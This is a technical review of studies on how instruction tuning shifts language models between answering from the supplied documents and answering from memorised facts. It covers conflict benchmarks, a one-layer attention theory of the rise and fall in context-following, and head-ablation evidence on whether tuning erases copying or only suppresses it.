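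Results on Natural Questions mostly followed the same pattern, but the tuned Mistral without its template scored higher than the pretrained one (34.8% against 28.9%). The low scores with templates are partly due to wordy replies. On Natural Questions, the researchers cut replies off after 15 tokens, and a reply that starts "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses up most of them before the answer. The Llama 2 chat model's score of 1.5% with its template is therefore poor evidence of how well it read the passages.

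In another version of the test, models could answer in up to 200 tokens and had to quote evidence for their answers. The pretrained models still did better. On TriviaQA with ten passages, pretrained Llama 2 scored 63.7% and the chat version without its template scored 56.0%.

However, a model can be accurate here without being faithful to its prompt. When the prompt had only one passage, that passage contained an accepted answer for 39.2% of the TriviaQA questions, but the pretrained Llama 2 answered 55.9% correctly. Even if it got every answerable question right, it also correctly answered another 16.7% of the questions without an accepted answer in the passage. It therefore correctly answered at least 27% of the questions whose passage didn't contain an accepted answer, although the prompt had told it to reply "NO-RES" to them.

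The Llama 2 chat model declined to answer 30.2% of the time in this situation, while the pretrained model rarely did. In these cases the pretrained model was more accurate but less faithful. When Cuconasu and colleagues removed the instruction to decline, the gap between the two models narrowed from 23.3 to 10.8 points with one passage and from 14.9 to 6.6 with ten, so more than half of the original gap depended on that instruction.

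Some of the refusals were mistakes. One question was which Microsoft tool is an alternative to the User State Migration Tool for smaller migrations. The passage named Windows Easy Transfer, but the tuned Mistral with its template replied "NO-RES". In an earlier experiment by the same group, where the prompt always included a passage with the answer, tuned models did slightly better than pretrained ones.

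### A trade-off between instructions and documents

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied retrieval heads) studied short answers, full-sentence answers and summaries. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer questions from passages and summarise news, then fine-tuned it further on 257,307 general instructions. They had removed instructions that came with a text, so the second round included almost no practice in using documents.

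For summaries and full-sentence answers, they measured faithfulness with a separate model that estimates how strongly a source sentence implies an output sentence. The method matches each output sentence with the source sentence that supports it best. For short answers, they checked whether the answer appeared word for word in the passage.

After the second round, the score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74, while faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Word overlap with the reference answers hardly changed (0.34 to 0.32). Faithfulness on short answers fell only slightly.

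Answers in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries. Longer answers have more room for unsupported statements, so Wu and colleagues looked separately at outputs no longer than the reference. Faithfulness fell substantially in these outputs too, though less than in long ones.

Wu and colleagues also trained in the opposite order, starting with Vicuna-7B, a chat model that other developers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on user conversations. Fine-tuning it on the document tasks raised its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.43 to 0.82 but lowered its instruction-following score from 0.79 to 0.49. When they mixed both kinds of data, the model scored 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.75 for instruction following, so most of the trade-off came from training on one kind of data at a time.

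The experiment is weaker evidence about whether pretrained models lose faithfulness when they are instruction-tuned. The model that fell from 0.82 to 0.55 had already been through SFT on documents, which may have produced much of its faithfulness. The result shows that later SFT can undo the effects of earlier SFT, and that SFT can improve faithfulness when the target answers depend on a document.

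### False statements in newer models

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They took 3,462 facts and contradicted each in 19 styles, from a plain assertion to sarcasm. After each false statement, they asked the model whether the false answer was right and, separately, whether the true one was. They counted a model as following the context only if it answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

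In most pairs, the pretrained version followed the false statement at least as often as the tuned one. The gap was particularly large for Gemma 3 12B and the 3B and 8B Llama models. Qwen3-8B was the main exception, as its tuned version followed the statements 18.1% more often. The general pattern agrees with *Rewired or Gated?*, in which tuned models from three families followed terse false statements much less often than pretrained ones did, but followed coherent passages almost as often.

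A model that follows such statements less often isn't necessarily less faithful to its prompt. One style of statement is "My brother believes the capital of France is London." This supports only a claim about what the brother believes, so a model that goes on to say London is the capital has misread it. A model that draws the same conclusion from "The capital of France might be London" has misread it too.

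In the three models with particularly large gaps, the gap was largest for statements that express certainty or doubt. That category includes both "definitely" and "might", so the tuned models may have become either more resistant to false claims in general or better at noticing doubt.

Du and colleagues tested each model only on facts it had answered correctly without the false statement, so the two versions in a pair answered partly different questions, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison. They also left undecided answers out of the denominator.

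### Steady accuracy and changing preferences

Other work has found that context-following rises and then falls during instruction tuning, but Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) saw no such decline in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and saved a copy every 1,000 steps of SFT. On two datasets of passages that contradict common knowledge, the model gave the passage's answer about 80–90% of the time throughout training. On a third dataset, where it had to judge claims against evidence, its accuracy was about 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

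What changed was the kind of passage the model used. To measure this, they compared passages the model had answered from correctly with passages where it had failed. For a property such as length, the measure is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{value for a random success} > \text{value for a random failure})$$

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the property doesn't separate successes from failures. During SFT, the value rose for word overlap between passage and question, and fell for passage length and for perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. The model increasingly favoured short, fluent passages that resembled the question.

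Word overlap here is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon" shares 5 of 7 words with the question "What is the capital of France?", a similarity of 0.71. "The French government sits in Lyon" suggests the same answer but shares only 1 of 11 words with the question, a similarity of 0.09.

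Such a preference can develop without changing the average rate of context-following. Suppose half the passages are plain and half are awkward, and the model follows 85% of each before SFT. If SFT raises this to 95% for plain passages and lowers it to 75% for awkward ones, the overall rate is still 85%. An experiment that tested only one kind of passage would find that SFT improved context-following if the passages were plain and harmed it if they were awkward.

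This is good evidence that SFT need not cause a large loss, but it comes from one small model, and accuracy could have fallen by several points while staying within 80–90%. One of the two conflict datasets, ConflictQA, comes from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, and models tend to follow that paper's fluent passages readily. Wangsajaya and colleagues found the same change in preferences in three larger or differently trained models, so that result is better supported than the steady accuracy.

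### Responding to a requested point of view

SFT can also make a model less responsive to prompt content other than facts, such as an instruction to answer from a particular cultural viewpoint. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The target answer to every training question took that same side. They then described one side in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly.

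As SFT continued, the models increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt requested the other. They also became worse at recognising which answer expressed which view. Llama 3.1's scores for following the requested side and recognising views both ended near zero. A small amount of further training on recognition questions alone raised both above 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained preference when the prompt requested neither side. The recognition questions were worded similarly to the prompts that requested a side, which may explain part of the recovery.

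This experiment shows that SFT can teach a model to give its usual answer despite a clear request in the prompt. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary instruction tuning has this effect. It also involved no documents or copying of facts.

### Why fair comparisons are difficult

A pretrained model works best when the prompt is a text to continue, whereas a chat model is trained with a chat template, so neither format is neutral for comparing them. Removing the template helped every tuned model in the needle test. But on TriviaQA questions without any passages, Cuconasu and colleagues found that removing it lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 54.9% to 25.5%. The pretrained version scored 57.4%, so someone who tested the tuned model only without its template would wrongly conclude that tuning had removed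 more than half of its recall.

Scoring rules can favour either kind of model. Pretrained models often ignore a requested output format, so *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) used a second, small language model to extract the final answers, without showing it the questions so that it could not supply answers of its own. Chat models wrap correct answers in extra words, which a strict check can mark as wrong. In Wu and colleagues' work, Vicuna-7B scored only 0.10 for faithfulness on short answers before it was trained on documents. Their check required the whole answer to appear in the passage, so "According to the passage, it is Lyon" would fail even if the passage named Lyon.

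One solution is to test the tuned model both ways, as Khalil and Mourad (2026) did for facts recalled from memory in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*. They asked for the areas of 100 places with no supporting text, accepted any figure within 5% of the right one, and reported each model's best result across several wordings.

| Model | Pretrained, completing a sentence | Tuned, in chat format | Tuned, completing a sentence |
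|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% |

The tuned models did worse in both formats, so the prompt format alone doesn't explain the gap. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts, because the right answer appeared at least once in 8 to 12 attempts for 95% of places before tuning and 69% after. But a fact that never appeared in those attempts could still be in the weights.

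In all four of these pairs, the tuned model recalled less without a document than the pretrained one, even when it used its better format. This complicates the idea that instruction tuning simply moves a model from its prompt to its memory, which should leave recall unchanged or improve it. Recall was also lower after tuning in all four pairs that Cuconasu and colleagues tested on TriviaQA without passages. On Natural Questions it was lower in three pairs, but the tuned Llama 3 8B recalled more than the pretrained version (27.8% against 22.0%). Tuning could still make a model rely more on memory relative to its prompt if it weakened the influence of the prompt more than that of the remembered fact.

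The hardest problem is that most released chat models have had preference training or reinforcement learning as well as SFT. Wang and colleagues also ran SFT alone, on public datasets, and the results depended heavily on the dataset. Llama-2-7B had a needle recall of 33.8% after SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT, and 98.5% after SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by a language model. Both tests used texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and neither supplied the opening words of the answer.

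On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the same two models scored 76.8% and 83.8%, although the prompts were worded slightly differently. The gap in needle recall between these two SFT runs is more than four times the largest gap between a released chat model and its pretrained version in the earlier comparison.

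## Why can instruction tuning shift a model from its prompt to its memory?

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models every 50 steps during SFT and found that context-following first rose and then fell, a pattern that a comparison of models only before and after tuning can't show. They attribute the fall to training examples whose context repeats facts the model has already memorized. In their account, these examples have little influence at first but dominate training once the model has learned to use the context in the other examples.

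### A rise and then a fall

In work presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on the public instruction datasets TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. They trained for at most two passes through the data. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, but training all the weights of Llama-2-7B on TULU produced the same pattern.

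They wrote two of their three conflict tests themselves and took the third from an existing benchmark.

| Test | Example prompt | Prompt's answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | A life of Enrico Fermi, born in Vinci in 1452, who paints the *Mona Lisa* | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| World facts | A passage in which Afghanistan moves its capital after an earthquake in 2030 | Herat | Kabul |
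| Quotes | A request to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | heavy | fonder |

The biographies cover 500 real people, and a program swapped the names to avoid accidentally leaving any trace of the originals. ChatGPT wrote the passages for the 400 world-facts questions. Goyal and colleagues noticed that the answer usually appeared near the beginning of the fluent passages in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, which made the test easy, so they spread the answers across different positions. The quotes test contains no document and measures whether a model follows an instruction that goes against a strong habit.

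During Llama-2-7B's training on TULU, context-following on the world-facts test rose from 40% to almost 90% early on, then gradually declined. On the quotes test, it rose from 40% to 70% before declining. The peak on quotes came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so repeated examples can't have caused the decline. Adding an instruction to answer only from the context didn't prevent it.

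Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving. One of them was SQuAD, the set of questions about short passages. Its passages mostly agree with the facts, so a model can score well by reading the passage or by remembering the answer, and a developer who monitored only SQuAD would have missed the decline.

Goyal and colleagues summarise Llama-2-7B's context-following on the conflict tests as rising from 30% to 60% and then dropping to around 35%, close to where it started. On this measure, SFT reversed most of its own gain but did not push the model below its pretrained level. The starting figure may be too low, however, because they tested every version with the fine-tuning dataset's instruction template, which the pretrained model had never been trained to use.

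### Ruling out simpler causes

Goyal and colleagues then looked for the cause, mostly with Llama-2-7B and Alpaca. They tested whether the model was memorising facts from the fine-tuning data that contradicted the test passages. For this they used a further test about capital cities, in which one passage suggests that the capital of France is Lyon. They removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention a country or its capital and trained again, but context-following still rose and then fell. The model was relying more on memory even for facts that the fine-tuning data didn't mention.

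Another possibility is that instruction datasets contain too few examples with a text to read. Wang and colleagues found that instructions that depend on a context were rare in all three datasets they examined, and they suspect that this teaches a model to give the user's text less weight. Only about 30% of the examples in Alpaca come with a context. Goyal and colleagues trained on those examples alone and the decline still occurred, so a shortage of them can't be the whole explanation.

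Context-following on the capitals test again rose and then fell during training on SQuAD, even though every SQuAD passage contains the answer word for word and so should be especially good at teaching a model to copy.

The last control discarded the 25% of examples whose target answers the model could best predict without the context. Training on the filtered Alpaca data barely reduced context-following from its peak. Applying the same filter to SQuAD eliminated the decline.

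This is the strongest evidence for their explanation. They don't report a run with a random quarter removed, but a smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the result, since keeping only the examples with a context had already removed about 70% of Alpaca without stopping the decline. It is less certain what the filter selects. Predictable answers may also be longer or more conventionally worded, and the experiment doesn't separate those properties from overlap with the model's memory.

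### When an answer doesn't need its context

Goyal and colleagues call an example context-critical if the model needs the context for the whole answer. In one of their examples, the context states that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has no stored information about Emmy, so it has to get the answer from the context. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the example is non-context-critical, because the model already associates Einstein with the violin. The target answer is the same in both cases, and the SFT loss doesn't distinguish between copying it from the context and recalling it from memory.

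To sort examples, they used the perplexity of the target answer without its context. For a question q and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_N, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a low value means that the model could largely guess the answer.

The formula also shows that a context can become redundant partway through the target. During SFT, the model predicts each target token given the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the instruction asks for the five top goalscorers of a given country, and the context names Argentina. The model needs the context to predict the first player. But once it has seen "Lionel Messi", "Gabriel Batistuta" is a good guess even without the context. If the instruction instead asks for the top five players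 in a table of scores, the model needs the table to predict every player.

Here are some invented probabilities for the two lists without their contexts, treating each name as one token:

| Target answer | First name | Each later name | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorers of the given country | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Top players in the table | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |

The first list has a much lower perplexity, although its first name is harder to guess than any name in the second. Four of its five tokens train the model to continue from the answer so far, with almost no practice at using the prompt. Long answers contain many more such tokens than short ones.

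*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), which Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) later published as *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, provides some related evidence. They fine-tuned pretrained models on the same target answers, either with or without a relevant text before them. When the models then answered questions with a document supplied, those trained without texts tended to attend most to the words they had already generated, while those trained with texts attended more to the document. We would expect this if SFT can teach a model to rely on its own answer. But the models that attended most to their own words were trained without documents, so the experiment doesn't test what redundant documents do.

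### The two-phase argument

To explain why context-following rises before it falls, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its prompt has three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The model predicts the answer from the last token, and its logits are

$$z = a_c\,v(c) + a_s\,v(s) + a_r\,v(r)$$

Here the a's are the attention weights on the three tokens, and v(c), v(s) and v(r) are the logits each token contributes when the head attends to it. As in larger models, attending to "Bangkok" amounts to copying from the context, and attending to "Thailand" amounts to recalling from memory.

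In the main result, training changes the attention weights but not the v's. The head starts with half its attention on the context, half on the subject and none on the relation. Under the paper's assumptions, an example whose correct answer is y then pulls attention towards the context with a strength of

$$g = \frac{a_c\,a_s}{\sqrt{2}}\,(1-p)\,\big(v_y(c) - v_y(s)\big)$$

where p is the probability the model gives to y, and v_y(c) and v_y(s) are the contributions of the context and the subject to the logit of y. A negative g is a pull towards the subject.

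The last bracket sets the direction of the pull, and the other two factors set its size. In a context-critical example, the subject doesn't favour any answer, so the bracket is positive. In a non-context-critical example, both tokens favour the right answer, but the researchers assume that the stored fact favours it more strongly, which makes the bracket negative. An example loses influence as the model's probability p for the answer rises, because 1 − p shrinks, and as attention concentrates on one token, because the product of a_c and a_s shrinks.

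At the start of instruction tuning, the context-critical examples contribute the larger gradients, which shift attention towards the context. The model soon learns these examples, and their gradients shrink. The remaining examples then shift attention back towards the subject, because recall can still reduce their loss slightly.

Proposition 1 makes this precise for two steps of training. If there are at least as many context-critical examples as others, some learning rate exists for which the first step moves attention towards the context and the next gradient points back towards the subject. Theorem 1 applies this to a knowledge conflict in which the model has memorised the true answer. It uses the ratio

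$$M = \frac{p(\text{context's answer})}{p(\text{context's answer}) + p(\text{memorised answer})}$$

and shows that M is higher after the first step than before it, and higher than after the second.

The proof differs slightly from the informal explanation. With a large enough learning rate, the first step moves nearly all the attention in context-critical examples to the context, so the product of the two attention weights almost vanishes. The product stays larger in the other examples, and this difference alone is enough to reverse the gradient. The proof therefore doesn't need 1 − p to become small for context-critical examples.

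Two further propositions describe what can make the shift worse. Under Proposition 2, training on an additional question that has no context, and whose answer the model has already memorised, strengthens the pull towards the subject and leaves the pull towards the context unchanged. Having too few examples with a context could therefore worsen the decline, though the decline can occur without such a shortage.

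In Proposition 3, training can also change the v's. After one step on the passage about Emmy, the weights have begun to associate Emmy with the violin. With enough training, the model could answer without the passage, and the example would no longer be context-critical.

### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the two kinds of example are equally common and their pulls differ only in direction and in the factor 1 − p.

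| | Early probability | Early pull | Late probability | Late pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-critical examples | 0.10 | 0.90 to context | 0.97 | 0.03 to context |
| Other examples | 0.70 | 0.30 to memory | 0.90 | 0.10 to memory |
| Difference | | 0.60 to context | | 0.07 to memory |

The model has improved on both kinds of example, but the larger pull now comes from the other kind. The late pull is about a ninth as strong as the early one, which would fit a fast rise followed by a gradual decline.

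In the one-layer model, the probability for the other examples would fall at first, because attention moves away from their better predictor. In the table it instead rises from 0.70 to 0.90, because a real network also learns other things, such as the format of the answers.

Suppose the model is given the passage about Lyon. With full attention, the context would add 4 to the logit of "Lyon", and the subject, "France", would add 6 to the logit of "Paris".

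| Stage of SFT | Attention to context | Logit of "Lyon" | Logit of "Paris" | Probability of "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 27% |
| Peak | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 88% |
| Later | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 50% |

The probabilities exclude all other tokens. Only the division of attention changes between the rows, while the contribution of "Lyon" at full attention and the stored fact about Paris stay the same.

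### How well the explanation fits real networks

The theory shows that an inversion can happen, but it analyzes a much simpler model than a real language model. The model has one layer, each answer is one token, and the result covers two training steps, whereas the declines in the experiments lasted for hundreds. The required learning rate may also be far larger than any a developer would choose.

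Goyal and colleagues tracked attention in Llama-2-7B while they trained it on Alpaca. Attention to the test passage, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. They make no causal claim from this. In a deep network, early layers can copy information from the passage into the vectors of later tokens, so an attention head may use the passage without attending to it directly.

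Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) provide better evidence about deep networks in *Information Abundance Paradox*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on difficult multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt contained eight documents, and they varied whether none, four or all eight came from the same field as the question. They then tested the models on new questions with documents that supported the right answer, documents that supported a wrong one, or no documents.

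Models trained with more relevant documents relied more on the context. They did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but they did worse without documents, and documents that supported a wrong answer misled them more easily. Compared with training on questions alone, training with eight relevant documents also shifted the gradient away from the feed-forward layers and towards attention. This shift was statistically significant in 19 of 20 combinations of model and field.

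The researchers then trained only one type of layer at a time in three of the smaller models. Training only attention made the models better at using helpful documents and more vulnerable to misleading ones. Training only the feed-forward layers gave better results without documents. This intervention in deep networks supports the part of the theory in which learning to use the context happens in attention.

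These results and the decline in the SQuAD experiment, which also trained on relevant passages, can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Goyal and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier peak, while Uzunoglu and colleagues compared finished models with each other. A model could fall from 90% to 70% and still follow its context more than a model trained on irrelevant documents. The exam questions were also hard, so relevant documents probably gave the models information they didn't have, which would make many of the examples context-critical.

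A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the idea that training favours whichever source makes the task easier. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch on puzzles, with worked examples in the prompt. As the number of worked examples grew, the models depended on them more for flipping bits and manipulating strings, but not for arithmetic modulo 10. The training gradients also got smaller with more worked examples only for the first two tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that the prompt offered a simpler solution to those tasks.

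One result is harder to reconcile with Goyal and colleagues' account. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* also varied whether the training texts and answers agreed with what the model already knew. The model averaged 59.2 across 11 question-answering datasets after training on material that mostly agreed with its memory, 53.6 after material that contradicted it, and 49.1 after material about invented things. If redundant texts teach a model to ignore its context, we might expect the first score to be the lowest. But only two of the 11 datasets were designed to expose failures to use the context. Memory may often have helped on the others, so the average doesn't measure the same thing as the conflict tests.

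One weakness of the conflict tests is that some of their passages are obviously false or inconsistent. One credits the *Iliad* to Johannes Kepler. Another gives Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as the recognised cause of the Gulf War, then says that Iraq invaded Qatar, so a model that answers "Kuwait" has arguably also taken its answer from the passage. Some of the decline could therefore reflect models getting better at noticing false or inconsistent text. The filtering result counts against this as the main explanation, since there is no obvious reason why removing predictable answers would stop a model from becoming more sceptical.

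### Does it happen in newer models?

Goyal and colleagues' three models date from 2023. The researchers also show the same problem in two ChatGPT conversations with newer models, where OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o answered from memory despite being told to rely on the supplied article. GPT-4o replied "thymine" when the article's answer was "guanine". Two hand-picked errors aren't enough to tell how often this happens or whether SFT caused it.

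Wangsajaya and colleagues came closest to replicating Goyal and colleagues' experiment, but they found that accuracy stayed steady while they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. One of their two conflict datasets was Goyal and colleagues' own, so easier passages can't explain the different result on that dataset, but the timing of the tests might. Wangsajaya and colleagues saved their first copy of the model after 1,000 steps, while Goyal and colleagues' two passes through Alpaca took no more than about 1,000 steps. Accuracy could have risen and fallen over that span before the first copy was saved. A large decline that continued throughout SFT should still have shown up in the later copies, and none did. Wangsajaya and colleagues also used a much smaller model and different training data.

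Other recent work, such as that of Du and colleagues, compares only finished models. In *Rewired or Gated?*, the tuned Qwen-2.5-3B followed even coherent passages less often than its pretrained version (87.8% against 100%). An inversion could produce such a gap, but so could a decline that began at the first step of SFT, or a drop caused by later preference training. A before-and-after comparison can also miss an inversion, as it would have for Goyal and colleagues' Llama-2-7B, where context-following rose and then fell.

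## Does fine-tuning erase copying or suppress it?

When a fine-tuned model answers "Paris" despite a passage that names Lyon, it may have lost the ability to copy from the passage, or it may still have the ability and not use it. Its test score is the same either way. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that we can't tell from accuracy at a single moment in training whether knowledge is gone or only hidden. The difference matters because a developer may be able to bring back a suppressed ability with a different prompt, but has to retrain the model to restore an erased one.

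### How to tell them apart

If fine-tuning has only suppressed copying, the attention heads that did the copying before should still do it whenever the model copies. A different prompt or a small intervention inside the network should bring the behaviour back, and brief retraining should restore it much faster than a model that never had the ability could learn it. If fine-tuning has erased copying, none of these predictions should hold.

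If a prompt restores copying, the ability survived fine-tuning, but a failed prompt doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because another prompt might work. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) gives an example from mathematical reasoning. A model trained about eight times on each of 579 worked solutions solved 95.4% of test problems. Twenty updates on everyday instructions reduced this to 59.3%, while a model trained once on each of many more solutions lost nothing. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the first model stopped too early closed only 41% of the gap between the two models, which meant the ability was lost by a criterion set in advance. But five updates of reasoning training on 160 new examples then closed 98% of the gap. Some recovery was always possible because Sheikh used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

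Retraining has the opposite weakness, since it can reteach a lost ability instead of revealing one that survived. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers retrained the model on half of the old data, tested it on the other half, and concluded that it still had the knowledge. This test works if the old task consists of separate facts, because learning one person's birthplace doesn't reveal another's. But copying is a single skill, so retraining on half of the examples could teach the model to handle the rest. A retraining test for copying therefore needs to compare the model with one that never learned to copy.

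### The same heads after tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* compared the attention heads behind knowledge conflicts in three pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. "Rewired" means that different heads take over after tuning, and "gated" means that the same heads remain but with different strengths. The tests covered 764 facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about which sport an athlete plays. One terse prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the sentence up to the name of the sport. The coherent version adds details such as his selection by an NBA team. Both models in a pair received the same text, without a chat template. The table shows how often each model followed the text.

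| Model | Terse, pretrained | Terse, tuned | Coherent, pretrained | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Undecided answers account for little of the drop in context-following on terse prompts. For Gemma, they rose from 0 to 48, about 6% of the prompts, while context-following fell by 50 points.

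To find the heads that most affect which answer the model chooses, the researchers estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the gap between the two answers' logits. They then compared the top ten heads before and after tuning, using the Jaccard similarity that Wangsajaya and colleagues used for words. If the two lists share nine heads, they contain 11 different heads in total, so the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. Eight shared heads give 0.67, and seven give 0.54. Two random lists would rarely share more than one head.

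Averaged over context heads and memory heads, the overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. The researchers had decided beforehand to count anything above 0.6 as preserved and anything below 0.3 as rewired, so Qwen only just passed. Two or three heads per family switched between favouring the context and favouring memory. Wu and colleagues also found overlap between the retrieval heads of pretrained and chat models.

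The connections between components changed more. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma. These figures depend on the cut-off. Qwen's overlap was 0.67 for the top ten connections and 0.35 for the top thousand. The researchers could measure connections only on the terse prompts, because their method couldn't line up the longer passages.

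The researchers also switched heads off by replacing their outputs with averages, because overlap alone doesn't show that the heads cause the answer. The table gives the percentage-point change in context-following on terse prompts.

| Model | Five context heads off | Five memory heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained | −31 | +8 |
| Llama, tuned | −10 | +4 |
| Qwen, pretrained | −41 | +20 |
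| Qwen, tuned | −12 | +15 |
| Gemma, pretrained | −83 | +10 |
| Gemma, tuned | −34 | +25 |

Switching off random heads in the same layers changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. The tuned models therefore still depend on their context heads when they follow the prompt. The effects are smaller after tuning partly because the tuned models follow the context less to begin with.

The last column is the more direct test of suppression, and its results are mixed. Switching off the memory heads reversed about a tenth of the drop in context-following that tuning caused in Llama, a third in Qwen and half in Gemma. The coherent passage brought context-following much closer to the pretrained level than switching off the heads did.

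### Lost faithfulness or sensible doubt?

The researchers interpret the fall on terse prompts as a sign that the tuned models became better at rejecting unsupported false claims, though it could also mean that tuning made them less faithful to their context. The prompts contained no instruction to answer from the text, and a single sentence is poor evidence that Messi plays basketball. The tuned models mostly followed the context when it was a fuller passage, which is better evidence.

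But the fuller passage differs in other ways too. It repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question, so a model whose copying had weakened might also follow it more often. Extra text can matter even when it adds no evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question, which raised context-following in the pretrained Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler lowered context-following in several newer models, by up to 38.8 points, so extra text can't be a general explanation for the effect of coherent passages.

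A change can be hard to see when scores are nearly perfect, so it helps to compare odds as well. With the terse prompt, Llama's odds of following the context fell by a factor of 5.8, from 2.08 to 0.36. With the coherent passage, they fell by a factor of 2.8, from 57.8 to 20.7. By this measure, the effect of tuning was smaller with the coherent passage but not negligible.

The main obstacle is that every conflicting statement in the test is false, so a model that has learned to detect false claims can get the same score as one that uses its context less. True but unfamiliar statements would help distinguish the two. Suppose the prompt names Vesna Pohl as the councillor for a small town, and the model has no stored answer. The model should copy her name as reliably as before if tuning only taught it to doubt statements that contradict its memory, but less reliably if tuning weakened copying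 in general. The needle tests come close to this, because no memorised fact competes with the sentence about the sandwich in Dolores Park. In those tests, the tuned models did as well as the pretrained ones once the chat template was removed.

A separate test could use a true update to a known fact. A model trained before Spain won the 2026 World Cup can't use its memory to tell "Spain are the world champions" from a false claim. If it rejects that sentence as often as an equally plausible false one, this harms users who supply new information. *Rewired or Gated?* warns of this risk for retrieval systems that supply facts in short sentences.

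Tuning also doesn't always make models rely more on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained models on facts from the same dataset, ParaConflict. After post-training, the share of memorised answers fell by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3, rose by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct, and fell by 5.0 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3. Neither general doubt nor a general loss of copying fits all three results, though the differences may not come from SFT alone.

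### Bringing an ability back without retraining

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, propose that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in its training data. One way to write the idea is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, t)$$

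where t is a possible task. Suppose that a model answers "Lyon" 95% of the time when it treats the Lyon prompt as a reading task and 5% of the time when it treats it as a general-knowledge question. If the reading task has a probability of 0.7, the model answers "Lyon" 68% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers that probability to 0.3, the rate falls to 32%, although the model reads exactly as well as before. These numbers are invented.

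To test the idea, Kotha and colleagues changed prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability. Most fine-tuning data is in English, so they translated the prompts into other languages. This recovered some of the in-context learning (working out a task from examples in the prompt) that instruction tuning had apparently removed. In-context learning isn't the same as faithful copying from a document, but both require the model to use information in its prompt.

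Even within one language, the wording of a question can greatly change how often a model answers from memory. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question about a capital with the opening "Of course, the capital of", the share of memorised answers from Qwen3-14B changed by 95 points. A low context-following rate under one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to follow the context.

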